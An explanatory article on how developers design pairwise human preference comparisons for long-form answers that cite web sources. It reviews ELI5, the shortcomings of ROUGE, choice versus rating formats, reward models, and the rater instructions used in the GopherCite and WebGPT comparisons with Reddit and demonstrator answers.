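# Designing pairwise human preference comparisons for long-form answers that cite web sources

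## What is being compared, and why ask for a choice instead of a score?

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same question and says which is better, or that they tie. AI developers use these comparisons to judge systems that answer open questions in prose and cite web pages as evidence. They count the choices to find out which system people prefer, and use them as training data for the next system. The results depend heavily on how the developers word the instructions and how much of each cited page they show.

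Suppose someone asks why biscuits go soft when they are stale, while bread goes hard, and receives two answers, both invented for this example. Answer A explains both changes by water. A dry biscuit absorbs moisture from the kitchen air, and a moist loaf loses it. This answer cites a home-baking blog. Answer B gives the same reason for the biscuit, but explains that bread hardens mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises, which happens even in a sealed bag. It cites a university's food-science page. Answer A is easier to follow, but answer B is more accurate. A reader who has never heard of starch recrystallising can't tell that from reading answer B, and may be persuaded more by the university's name than by the chemistry.

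The rater is the person who has to pick one of the two texts, and may be a crowd worker, a contractor, an expert or an ordinary user. The texts are short examples of long-form answers, which respond to an open question in a paragraph or more and have no single correct wording. A citation points from a statement to a web page that should support it, often with a quoted passage. The overall preference is the rater's single final choice, all things considered. A tie means that the rater judges neither answer to be better, and interfaces usually label it "equally good" or "about the same".

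### Why word-overlap scores failed

The stale-biscuit question is adapted from one in *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a young child could follow. The original question asks why Oreos soften with age when bread hardens, and its Reddit answer gives the same explanation about water as answer A. The researchers kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers had two more upvotes than downvotes, and they used the highest-voted answer as the reference. About 45% of the questions are "why" questions. The answers average 130 words, compared with two or three in older question sets such as TriviaQA and SQuAD.

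Early work on answers with citations usually took its questions from ELI5. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used ELI5 questions for 98% of the comparisons in *WebGPT*, which they collected to train an OpenAI model that searches the web before answering. DeepMind used ELI5 a year later for GopherCite, a system that backs its answers with quoted passages.

Human judgement is slow, so Fan and colleagues also scored answers automatically with ROUGE, a family of measures that compare the words of a machine's text with those of a reference. ROUGE-L, one variant, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *m* words, the machine's text *c* words and the reference *r* words, the score is usually 2*m*/(*c* + *r*), which researchers multiply by 100. Suppose the reference is "biscuits go soft because they take in water". The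 false sentence "biscuits go soft because they give off water" shares six words in order with it and scores 75, while the correct paraphrase "a cookie absorbs damp from the air" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Longer texts weaken this effect but don't remove it. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed that the lead meant little by running the leaderboard's measure on texts that made no attempt to answer the question and on answers written by people.

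| Text scored | ROUGE-L on ELI5 validation questions |
|---|---|
| An answer to a random, unrelated question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier system that retrieves documents | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |

A copied question scored higher on ROUGE-L than two serious systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. But when Krishna and colleagues showed people the new system's answer next to the longest human one, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% the system's, with 18% ties. In a test that matters more for answers with citations, the researchers replaced the documents the system had retrieved with random Wikipedia paragraphs. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, so a developer could not have learned from the score whether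 the system used its sources at all.

The cause is the questions themselves, because people can explain something like stale bread in many good ways and a reference answer gives only one. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, measured how much two human answers to the same ELI5 question overlap and found a ROUGE-L of only 16.9. The figure was 49.6 on their own set of ambiguous factual questions, where trained writers worked from a shared list of facts. Reddit users can also read earlier replies before they write, as Krishna and colleagues point out, and may try to add something different. Newer metrics did not solve the problem. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tested twelve automatic metrics and found none that reliably matched human preferences between long-form answers. On pairs of model answers from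 the WebGPT data, ROUGE gave the answer people preferred a higher score 53% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time.

### A choice, a rating or a ranking

Developers could ask people to score each answer, say from 1 to 7, but people use scales differently, so an average score mixes differences between answers with differences between raters. Scores also bunch near the top, which leaves little room to separate a good answer from a better one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored a small language model's answers out of 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got full marks.

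A choice needs no shared scale, since a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer B to A. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with fifteen experts who judged 150 Chinese paintings using both choices and scores. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the experts reached 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with scores. Agreement was still higher with choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

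Paintings are very different from cited answers, and the gain looks smaller for text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate the same translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or only chose the better of two. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.235, 0.359 and 0.240 in that order for English to German, and 0.218, 0.251 and 0.238 for Chinese to English. Compared with marking errors in one translation at a time, only choosing the better one raised agreement slightly. The only large gain was for English to German, when translators marked errors in both versions side by side.

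Seeing two answers together also has a benefit that agreement figures don't measure, because one answer can expose a fault in the other. A rater who sees only the water explanation for bread has little reason to doubt it, but seeing the starch explanation beside it provides one. Song and colleagues saw something similar in the Chinese translations, where side-by-side marking turned up many accuracy errors that translators had missed when they saw one version alone.

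Raters can also rank three or more answers. Organisers of the main machine-translation evaluation moved to rankings of five outputs in 2007, hoping to improve agreement. One ranking of five contains ten pairwise verdicts, which is efficient in theory, but long-form answers take a lot of reading. The volunteers in the study by Krishna and colleagues needed about two minutes for each pair and found the length taxing, and reading five answers with five sets of sources would be much more work. A lighter alternative is to have raters name only the best and worst of four answers, which settles five of the six possible pairs.

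Comparing answers in pairs can be slow, because *n* answers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested several methods on the same eight texts from four language models. Participants took 61 minutes on average to compare all 28 pairs, 38 minutes to pick the best and worst of four, and 26 minutes to give marks on a five-point scale. Song and colleagues, however, estimated that choosing was about a third cheaper than their standard method. These findings are compatible because choosing is faster than marking errors in detail but slower than giving a single mark, especially when every text is compared with every other. Developers can also compare only some of the pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did when they used half.

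The evaluation format may not change which model comes first. In the comparison by Popp and colleagues, GPT-4 came first under every method, while the order of the models below it shifted. With only five participants per method, some of that shifting may be noise. The evidence on individual answers is more worrying. Bansal and colleagues converted pairs of scores into implied choices and found that these disagreed with direct choices on the same pairs in 58% of 500 cases. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it includes pairs with equal scores where the rater picked a winner when asked directly. The disagreements also fell mostly on pairs that people saw as close in quality. Still, some of the conflict seems to come from a change in what people look for, since they sometimes gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both.

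### What a choice leaves out

If both answers about stale bread were wrong, the rater would still pick one, and the vote would look the same as a vote between two excellent answers. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because a tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) notes the same limit in automatic judges: pairwise methods often can't give a single text an absolute score, which a developer needs to set a pass mark. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by combining the two formats. They used the choices to order the paintings and set the scale using paintings whose marks the experts largely agreed on.

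A plain choice also doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other. Many developers therefore offer five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". This is useful partly because it shows which votes are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first said "much better", but 59%, not far above a coin toss, when they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" votes.

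A choice doesn't record the rater's reason, and for cited answers this is the most important loss. One rater may choose answer A because it is clear, another because a blog it cites looks friendly, and a third because the chemistry in B seems made up. All three votes are identical in the data. Xu and colleagues asked experts in seven fields to choose between long-form answers and justify each choice in a paragraph. The experts often disagreed, and their justifications showed that this was because they gave different weight to properties such as completeness, accuracy and ease of understanding. Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall score isn't meaningful for such answers, and that evaluators should ask about the properties separately.

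That conclusion is too strong if the developer only wants to know which of two products people would rather use. Overall preference is then the right thing to measure, whatever the reasons behind it, but it's a poor measure of which product is more accurate. Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners as they set up AI judges, and found that they preferred direct scoring when they wanted clarity and control over single items, and pairwise comparison when the criteria were subjective.

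### The two uses of the votes

The older use of the votes is to rank systems. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. Krishna and colleagues' system won 14% of its comparisons with human answers and tied 18%, so its win rate was 23%. Nakano and colleagues reported a 69% win rate for WebGPT against the top Reddit answers. To compare many systems, developers often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into one strength score per system.

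The other use is to train a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Nakano and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 comparisons. It takes in a question and an answer with its references and outputs a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater would choose one over the other. The developers then had WebGPT write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest number. Raters preferred these answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

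A flaw in the instructions does more damage in training than in ranking. Suppose the wording leads raters to favour a confident tone. In a ranking, if two systems sound equally confident on average, the flaw adds noise but favours neither. But if a reward model learns the same preference and is used to choose among 64 drafts, it will tend to select the more confident ones. If quality and confidence vary independently among the drafts, both in a bell curve, and the reward model gives confidence half the weight of quality, the winning draft will be about two standard deviations above average in quality and about one above average in confidence. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher rewards, can push further in the same direction. To limit this, Nakano and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

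A second round of comparisons under the same instructions won't reveal the problem, because the new raters will also favour the confident tone. Bansal and colleagues found a related effect when they trained one reward model on choices and another on scores, then used each to select answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over the original system, and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. Most of the apparent advantage of training on choices depended on also testing with choices.

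## What were raters told when GopherCite was compared with Reddit answers?

DeepMind gave raters different instructions for two kinds of comparison involving GopherCite's answers. In the main task, raters chose between two answers, each with a quotation in a separate box. In the other, they chose between GopherCite's answer to an ELI5 question and the top-voted answer on Reddit. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) includes both sets of instructions in full.

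GopherCite is a version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. It sends the question to Google Search, reads pages from the results and writes a short claim in its own words, followed by the title of one page and a passage from it. While the model copies the passage, the software can block any word that departs from the source, which keeps the quotation exact. The model writes many drafts, and a reward model picks one. In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) called the quotation a critical difference from LaMDA, a Google system that sometimes gave users only a web address.

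Reddit users write free text, and many cite no sources. If raters had seen GopherCite's two-part answers next to ordinary Reddit posts, they could have told immediately which was which, and some might have voted for the model only because its answer had a source. The researchers therefore selected Reddit answers that resembled GopherCite's, then changed how both kinds looked.

### Which Reddit answers qualified

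The researchers kept a question only if its top Reddit answer contained a web link. Links to other ELI5 answers didn't count, because posts that relied on them often made little sense alone. They also left out edited posts, because these often refer to other comments in the thread.

The post also had to be 316 to 1,313 characters long, or roughly 50 to 220 words. Those limits came from GopherCite's answers to ELI5 training questions, 90% of which fell within them, counting the claim, quotation and page title together.

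Because GopherCite searches the web, it could have found the original Reddit thread and repeated the human answer. To prevent this, the researchers excluded Reddit from its searches and dropped questions whose top search results linked to the ELI5 forum.

They drew 150 of the remaining questions at random and reported results for the 121 that had ratings for every version of the model. The other 29 probably went missing because raters could skip questions, as happened on the paper's other main dataset. If raters skipped the confusing questions, the final set is a little clearer than the original 150.

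Because of the filtering, the test covers only ELI5 questions that a Reddit user had already answered well with a source. Someone who links to a source has usually made more effort than the average Reddit user, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that this made the human answers harder to beat. They also note that the remaining questions were better posed and easier to answer with evidence, which should help a system that depends on finding a page to quote.

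### Making the two answers look alike

The researchers merged GopherCite's claim and quotation into one block of text, using one of three templates chosen at random. Suppose the model claims that bread hardens because its starch recrystallises, and quotes a page called "Why bread goes stale" (both invented). One template shows the claim, then the line "According to the page 'Why bread goes stale' [1]:", then the quotation, with the web address at the bottom beside another [1]. A second template introduces the quotation with "See this fragment from". The third puts the quotation in quotation marks and names the page after it.

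The Reddit answers needed less work. The researchers left the human explanations alone and put the citations into the same format as the model's.

Later evidence suggests that this standardising was worth doing. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 169 choices between cited answers to scientific questions. Some answers had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries with no matching number in the text. The more of these mismatches an answer had, the less likely raters were to choose it. Those raters could open the sources, so a missing entry may have annoyed them partly because it stopped them checking. GopherCite's raters couldn't check sources, but an untidy link might still have made a good Reddit answer look careless.

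### What raters had to do

The raters were new to the project. They saw a question and two answers in random order, each in a single text box. The researchers told them that every answer would cite sources, and that they should not visit the cited pages or use outside tools such as Google Search. Raters could still judge from a page's address or title how reliable it was likely to be, and let this affect their choice. In the stale-bread example, a rater could favour the answer with the university's address without knowing whether the page mentions starch.

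Raters were told to first tick a box for each plausible answer, meaning one that would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. If only one answer was plausible, they had to prefer it. In one published failure, GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside and replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this claim, but the paper marks the answer as implausible because it doesn't explain anything. Under the Reddit instructions, it would lose to any plausible human answer.

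If both answers passed, or both failed, raters could choose freely. The researchers suggested four criteria:

- Helpfulness, which the instructions don't explain further.
- Natural writing, in the sense of text that is fluent and hangs together.
- Conviction, or whether the answer persuades the rater that it is correct.
- Detail, up to a point. An answer needs enough of it to be convincing, but shouldn't become tiring to read.

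Conviction appears twice in this list, once by name and once as the test of whether an answer has enough detail. The researchers didn't rank the criteria and said only that raters "can use" them, so two careful raters could weigh them differently while both following the instructions.

Raters had to try to find a reason to choose one answer, and could press an "Unsure" button if they couldn't find one. They had to justify their choice in at least seven words and be specific about which parts of the answers mattered. If an answer was implausible, they also had to explain why. Because the answers appeared in random order, the researchers asked raters to call them "selected" and "unselected" rather than left and right. The seven-word minimum makes careless clicking slower, but it is easy to meet. "This one is clearer and more detailed" is long enough, though it doesn't show what the rater found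 clearer.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes how 16 people compared long research reports written by AI systems, following instructions similar in several ways to GopherCite's. They also had to give a reason of one to three sentences, and the researchers removed anything that might identify the system behind each report. But these raters had no "Unsure" button, so they had to pick a side, and the majority vote of at least three raters decided each pair. This method tends to produce a split vote when two reports are equally good. GopherCite's raters could record their doubt directly, but the button also made it easy to avoid a hard comparison.

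### How the main task differed

The main task supplied most of GopherCite's training data, so its instructions shaped the model that the Reddit raters later judged.

| | Main GopherCite task | Comparison with Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| What raters knew about the writer | An "untrustworthy" machine-learning model | Nothing |
| Layout | Claim and quotation in separate boxes | One block of text |
| Web address | Hidden | Visible |
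| Reliability of the source | Assume that Wikipedia is always correct | Judge from the address or title, if they wished |
| Boxes to tick | Plausible, supported | Plausible |
| Automatic winner | The only answer with both ticks | The only plausible answer |
| Other criteria | Helpful, less to read, fluent | Helpful, fluent and coherent, convincing, detailed up to a point |
| If neither is better | Both good, both bad, or unsure | Unsure |
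| Written reason | At least seven words | At least seven words |

The biggest change is that raters no longer had a "supported" box to tick. In the main task, they ticked it only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they knew the answer was false, or needed any more information, they had to leave the box empty. Menick and colleagues dropped it from the Reddit comparison because they felt it no longer made sense for free text. This was reasonable, because a Reddit answer with only a link gives the rater no evidence to judge, and most such answers would have failed.

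But dropping the box also changes which answers can win. When someone asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage that gave its religion, location and status as a historic monument. The passage doesn't mention fame, and the paper marks the answer as plausible but not supported. In the main task, this answer would automatically lose to one marked both plausible and supported. Under the Reddit instructions, it would count as plausible and could then win by being more fluent or detailed. Raters could still find the answer less convincing because of the gap, but no rule required them to.

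The Reddit comparison also changed what had to convince raters, from the evidence in the main task to the answer itself, so a confident tone or a wealth of detail could persuade them. "Convincing answers are better" became a separate criterion only after the researchers had removed the check on evidence. It's a reasonable substitute for that check if the aim is to learn which answer people would believe, but a poor one for learning which answer is well supported.

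The advice on length was also nearly the opposite. In the main task, the researchers told raters to favour answers that required less reading, for example because the evidence was shorter. They described a good claim as brief, and their nearly perfect example was just "23.4°", the tilt of the Earth's axis. In the Reddit comparison, they told raters to reward detail until it became a burden.

This may have put GopherCite at a disadvantage. Its reward model was trained on about 27,000 human comparisons, plus nearly 6,000 that researchers generated from a fact-checking dataset. Only about 5,300 of the human comparisons concerned ELI5 questions, while about 18,000 concerned questions that people had typed into Google, many of which need only a name or a date. So the reward model learned to select answers for people who wanted brief replies, but the raters in the Reddit test wanted more detail.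 Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they trained a reward model on one kind of feedback and tested it with another.

The main task also had separate buttons for a tie between two good answers and a tie between two bad ones, whereas the Reddit comparison had only "Unsure".

Raters in the main task also read a warning that an answer might be false or a deliberate lie. In the Reddit comparison, giving this warning only about the model's answer would have revealed which answer the model wrote. The researchers could have given it about both answers, which might have made raters more sceptical of the human answers too.

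The researchers removed the web address from the main task so that raters would judge the passage by itself. They also asked raters to treat Wikipedia as always correct, although GopherCite took its quotations for ELI5 questions from the wider web. The main task therefore tested whether a passage supports a claim, and raters considered whether the source was trustworthy only in the comparison with Reddit.

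### The result

Raters preferred the best version of GopherCite to the Reddit answer 42.9% of the time (±7.4 points), with each tie counted as half a win. The top of that range is just over 50%, so the two may be equally popular, though the result leans towards the human answers. DeepMind left this comparison out of its announcement. It reported that GopherCite answered explanation-seeking questions correctly and with satisfactory evidence about 67% of the time, a figure based on the plausible and supported boxes.

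The researchers tested four versions of the system on both measures. The two weakest used Gopher without fine-tuning, with a few examples in the prompt. One wrote its own quotations, and the other used ROUGE to find the passage that best matched its answer.

| Version | Plausible and supported | Preferred to Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with examples, writing its own quotations | 20.7% | 30.4% |
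| Gopher with examples, quotations chosen by ROUGE | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuned, best draft chosen by a reward model | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning added, best draft chosen by a reward model | 66.9% | 42.9% |

The first measure more than tripled from the top row to the bottom, while preference rose by only 12.5 points. Raters may still have cared a good deal about evidence once the "supported" box was gone. Suppose that, in every version, answers with both ticks beat Reddit at one fixed rate and the rest beat it at a lower one. The straight line that best fits the four rows then puts those rates at about 53% and 24% respectively, and all four preference figures fall within about one point of that line.

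This calculation is rough because each preference figure has a margin of about seven points and the two rates may differ between versions. It also can't separate the effect of support from that of plausibility, and the rule about a lone plausible answer could account for much of the gap. Still, the figures are consistent with GopherCite roughly matching the Reddit answers when its own answer was sound and losing about three times in four when it wasn't.

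A later comparison suggests that much of raters' preference depends on something other than plausibility and support. DeepMind kept both checks for Sparrow, a dialogue system it built after GopherCite. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that when the two systems were tested together, their answers were rated both plausible and supported at similar rates, but raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. The 90% range was 56% to 70%, so the preference is unlikely to be chance.

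Menick and colleagues thought that preferences in the Reddit comparison were "often based on the answer's structure rather than its content". As an example, they quoted a rater who sometimes found it hard to decide which answer was more credible because both gave much the same information in different words. That comment shows that some pairs were close, but not how often structure decided the vote. The researchers had collected written reasons for the choices, and a count of how many mentioned layout, length or wording would have been much stronger evidence.

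Their remark is consistent with the rough calculation above. If a sound GopherCite answer was about as good as the Reddit one, raters would have found little difference in content and would naturally have judged the answers by how they read.

### What the reformatting could not equalise

GopherCite's answers always contained a passage from the source. A Reddit answer had to contain a link, but not a quotation, and raters weren't allowed to open the link. Raters could compare GopherCite's claims with the quoted evidence, but for many human answers they had to trust that the page said what the writer implied. Putting the links into the same format made the answers look more alike, but raters still had less evidence for many of the Reddit answers.

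This should have helped GopherCite on conviction, but the quotation also used up space. In one of the paper's sample outputs, about whether microwaves destroy nutrients, the model's claim is 13 words long and the quotation is about 100, including a sentence that repeats most of the claim. Merged into one text, they would read as a very short answer followed by a long extract that makes the same point. A Reddit user writing the same number of words could use nearly all of them for an explanation suited to the person who asked.

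The length filter couldn't fix this because it counted GopherCite's quotation as part of its answer. As the researchers noticed, the model's claims were therefore still shorter on average than the Reddit answers. If they had matched the length of the claim alone to the Reddit answer, the model's merged answer would have been much longer than the human one.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 write answers that consisted mostly of exact quotations, then reword them to different degrees. The 31 crowd workers checked the quoted answers fastest, and simply paraphrasing the quotations raised the checking time by more than 40%. But they found the quoted answers less fluent and less useful than the reworded ones. The effect may be weaker for GopherCite, which mixes the two formats by starting with a claim in the model's own words. Still,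 a quotation could plausibly win votes by making an answer more convincing and lose them by making it less fluent and helpful. The 42.9% figure combines both effects, so it can't be used to tell which was larger.

The templates may also have helped raters tell the model's answers from Reddit's. Every merged answer followed one of three patterns, with a claim, a quotation and one source, while Reddit answers vary much more and can include jokes, personal experience or several links. A rater who judged several pairs could learn to recognise the patterns, even without knowing that a machine was involved.

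OpenAI handled the difference between its model's answers and Reddit's in the opposite way. Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers before the comparison, to make them look more like ordinary posts. They also told raters to look up doubtful claims with a search engine, which DeepMind had forbidden. The researchers still thought that WebGPT's style made it recognisable. They also warned that some Reddit answers contained links that raters weren't supposed to follow, which could have counted against those answers.

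WebGPT's 69% win rate therefore doesn't show that it was better than GopherCite, or that removing citations helps a model. The questions and the raters were different, and OpenAI hadn't limited the Reddit answers it used to ones with sources. Menick and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures.

A fairer test of GopherCite would have added a relevant quotation from the linked page to each Reddit answer. The researchers could then have shown the same pairs to other raters with every quotation removed. Comparing GopherCite's win rates in the two versions would have shown how much the quotations helped or hurt it. Adding quotations would have taken work, and some of the links probably led to videos or dead pages. It would also have meant testing edited answers instead of what people wrote on Reddit.

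## How did WebGPT break the judgement into steps?

WebGPT's answers take more checking than GopherCite's because they draw on several passages instead of one. The model, a version of GPT-3, searches the web through Bing and copies extracts from the pages it reads. The software stores each extract with the page's title and domain name. The model then writes its answer from the extracts and adds numbered citations. Within one answer, some sentences may have a good source, some a poor one and some none. Nakano and colleagues therefore had raters check each answer claim by claim before choosing between the two.

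Raters received a video and a detailed document that explained seven steps:

1. Read the question. If it makes no sense, or nobody should answer it, flag it and skip the rest.
2. Read the first answer and the extracts it cites.
3. Rate how trustworthy each source is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how much support it has and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
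6. Compare the two answers on how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contain, how useful their information is at each level of support, and how coherent they are.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

Every rating in the last two steps used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters didn't have to research whether it was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Checking a claim against an extract is easier to do and to write rules for, so two raters are more likely to agree. However, a model can cherry-pick the extracts. The rules also left a lot to the rater's discretion. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it said that deciding which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need a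 source was a difficult judgement call.

For the final verdict, the researchers encouraged raters to use their best judgement but to consider five things, roughly in this order of priority:

1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information.
2. Whether it answers the core question.
3. Whether it adds other helpful information, even if this doesn't answer the question directly.
4. How coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors.
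5. How much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up the list in extreme cases.

WebGPT's order is unusual in putting unsupported information above answering the question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also gave its raters, who compared long research reports, an order to use when criteria conflicted: whether the report answered the question, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. Evidence counted only as part of usefulness. A report that answered the question with a few unsupported claims could therefore beat a well-sourced one that missed the point, whereas WebGPT's order, taken literally, would favour the well-sourced one.

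### The steps applied to a short pair

Suppose the question is why onions make people cry. Both answers and their sources are invented, and real WebGPT answers are longer.

Answer A reads: "Cutting an onion releases a gas that stings the eyes [1]. Putting the onion in the fridge first halves the amount of gas." Answer B reads: "Cutting an onion lets an enzyme react with sulphur compounds, which produces a gas that stings the eyes [1]. The ancient Egyptians also grew onions [2]."

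The question makes sense, so the rater reads the answers and extracts, rates the sources and marks the claims. The labels below are simplified.

| Claim | Source | Support | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cutting releases a stinging gas | University gardening page | Strong | High |
| A: chilling halves the gas | None | None | Some |
| B: an enzyme reaction produces the gas | Cookery blog | Weak, because the rater doubts the blog | High |
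| B: the Egyptians grew onions | Museum page | Strong | None |

In the sixth step, the rater prefers B on unsupported information because A's claim about the fridge has no support. A does better on irrelevant information. It also does better on coherence, because B abruptly changes the subject to Egypt at the end. B's explanation is more informative than A's but has weaker support.

Both answers address the core question, so the rough order of priority favours B, and the rater chooses "B better". The person who asked might well have found the fridge tip the most useful sentence in either answer, and the tip might be true, but the rater doesn't look it up. Another rater could consider it common knowledge that a cold onion stings less, overlook the word "halves", and choose A.

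### The cost, and the steps raters could skip

A comparison took about 10 minutes on average. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers had needed about two minutes, but they had no cited extracts to read. At that rate, WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons come to almost 3,600 hours of work. Nakano and colleagues knew the usual advice to make labelling tasks quick and repeatable, but didn't see a straightforward way to split this one into much simpler tasks.

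For most of the project, WebGPT required raters to complete every part in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, they could skip everything except the final verdict. This presumably kept them in practice without making them mark every claim in every comparison.

The average time suggests raters did much more than the minimum. If they had spent only two minutes on each comparison with optional steps, the compulsory ones would have had to take 82 minutes each for the average to reach 10. They must have spent some of the extra time reading extracts, but they probably also marked some claims voluntarily. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

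Late in the project, the researchers removed the option to flag bad questions because they thought raters were overusing it. They also made two of the comparisons in the sixth step compulsory, those for unsupported information and coherence.

Only the final verdict was used in training, so the earlier steps could improve the model only by changing which answer raters chose or how consistently they chose it.

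### Whether raters followed the order of priority

Raters could explain their choice in a comment, and these comments suggest that support mattered less to them than its place at the top of the list implies. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 comments on pairs in which one answer came from WebGPT and the other from a person. Raters most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand. They mentioned factuality 20 times, while the subject experts hired by Xu and colleagues mentioned it 36 times in 50 justifications. The WebGPT raters also cared more than the experts about whether an answer was concise and specific, and less about whether it was complete.

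This doesn't prove that raters ignored the list. If both answers in a pair were well supported, a rater who followed the list would have had to choose based on something else. The comments were also optional and often short, and the two groups judged different questions.

Still, the ratings also suggest that unsupported information did not dominate the final verdict. Xu and colleagues obtained OpenAI's evaluation data comparing three versions of WebGPT with human answers. The human answers won 52% of comparisons on factuality, which here meant whether the extracts backed the answer, 70% on coherence and 61% overall. If unsupported information had dominated, the overall figure should have been closer to 52%. The factuality figure comes from only 149 pairs, against 637 for the overall one, so the gap is suggestive at best.

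### The short version for Reddit answers

The human answers in those comparisons came from demonstrators, whom OpenAI paid to answer questions using the same text-based browser as the model. They collected extracts in the same way as the model and took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers had given demonstrators and raters nearly the same criteria, so the seven-step procedure needed no changes for these comparisons.

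WebGPT replaced this procedure for the comparison with the highest-voted Reddit answers, partly out of concern that its detailed criteria might not match what real users want. New contractors who hadn't seen the detailed document compared the answers using about a page of instructions, with the model's citations removed to disguise which answers were its own.

| | Comparison with demonstrators | Comparison with Reddit |
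|---|---|---|
| Raters | Contractors trained in the seven steps | New contractors |
| Sources | Citations and extracts for both answers | None for the model's answer; any links in the Reddit answer remained |
| Judging facts | Do the extracts or common knowledge support the claim? | Is the claim accurate? |
| Outside research | Not required | Use a search engine for claims that aren't obvious |
| Ratings | Claims and sources, then comparisons on several criteria and overall | Accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness |
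| Best model's win rate | 56% | 69% |

The long and short instructions differed most in how raters judged facts. With the long instructions, raters could accept a false claim if a source that looked reliable supported it. With the short ones, they had to decide whether the claim was true, and the researchers warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or made-up information. Raters weren't allowed to click on links in an answer, so they had to judge a Reddit post that relied on a link by the rest of its text.

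ELI5 questions can be years old, so WebGPT told raters to count an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all valid answers to "Who is the president of the United States?"

In the short version, raters judged overall usefulness by considering which answer would be more helpful to the person who had asked. In the final question of the long version, they similarly judged usefulness to the asker, "all things considered". The difference is that the short version gave raters no order of priority for deciding.

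### Why the two results don't share a scale

These win rates may not justify concluding that the model is slightly better than a paid demonstrator and much better than a Reddit user, or using the two rates to compare the human answers with each other. That comparison would convert the model's 69% win rate against Reddit to odds of about 2.2 to 1, and its 56% win rate against the demonstrators to about 1.3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second would give the demonstrators odds of about 1.75 to 1 against Reddit, or a win rate of 64%.

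That calculation assumes both groups of raters were measuring the same quality. But the tests differed in their raters, instructions and evidence, as well as in the answers the model was compared against, and any of these could have changed the result. Nakano and colleagues didn't report a direct comparison between demonstrators and Reddit users that would confirm the 64%. They could have isolated the effect of the instructions by removing the citations from the pairs of model and demonstrator answers, then giving half the raters the short instructions and the other half a version of the long ones that didn't depend on sources.

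### Which result deserves more trust

Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful. Their first reason is that facts are hard to check without references, because even a rater with a search engine often needs expertise. Krishna and colleagues' experience supports this, since their volunteers, mostly computer science students, could consult Wikipedia but still struggled to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects. References help a rater check whether an answer has support, but a rater who sees only a few extracts can't easily tell what the answer got wrong by leaving something out.

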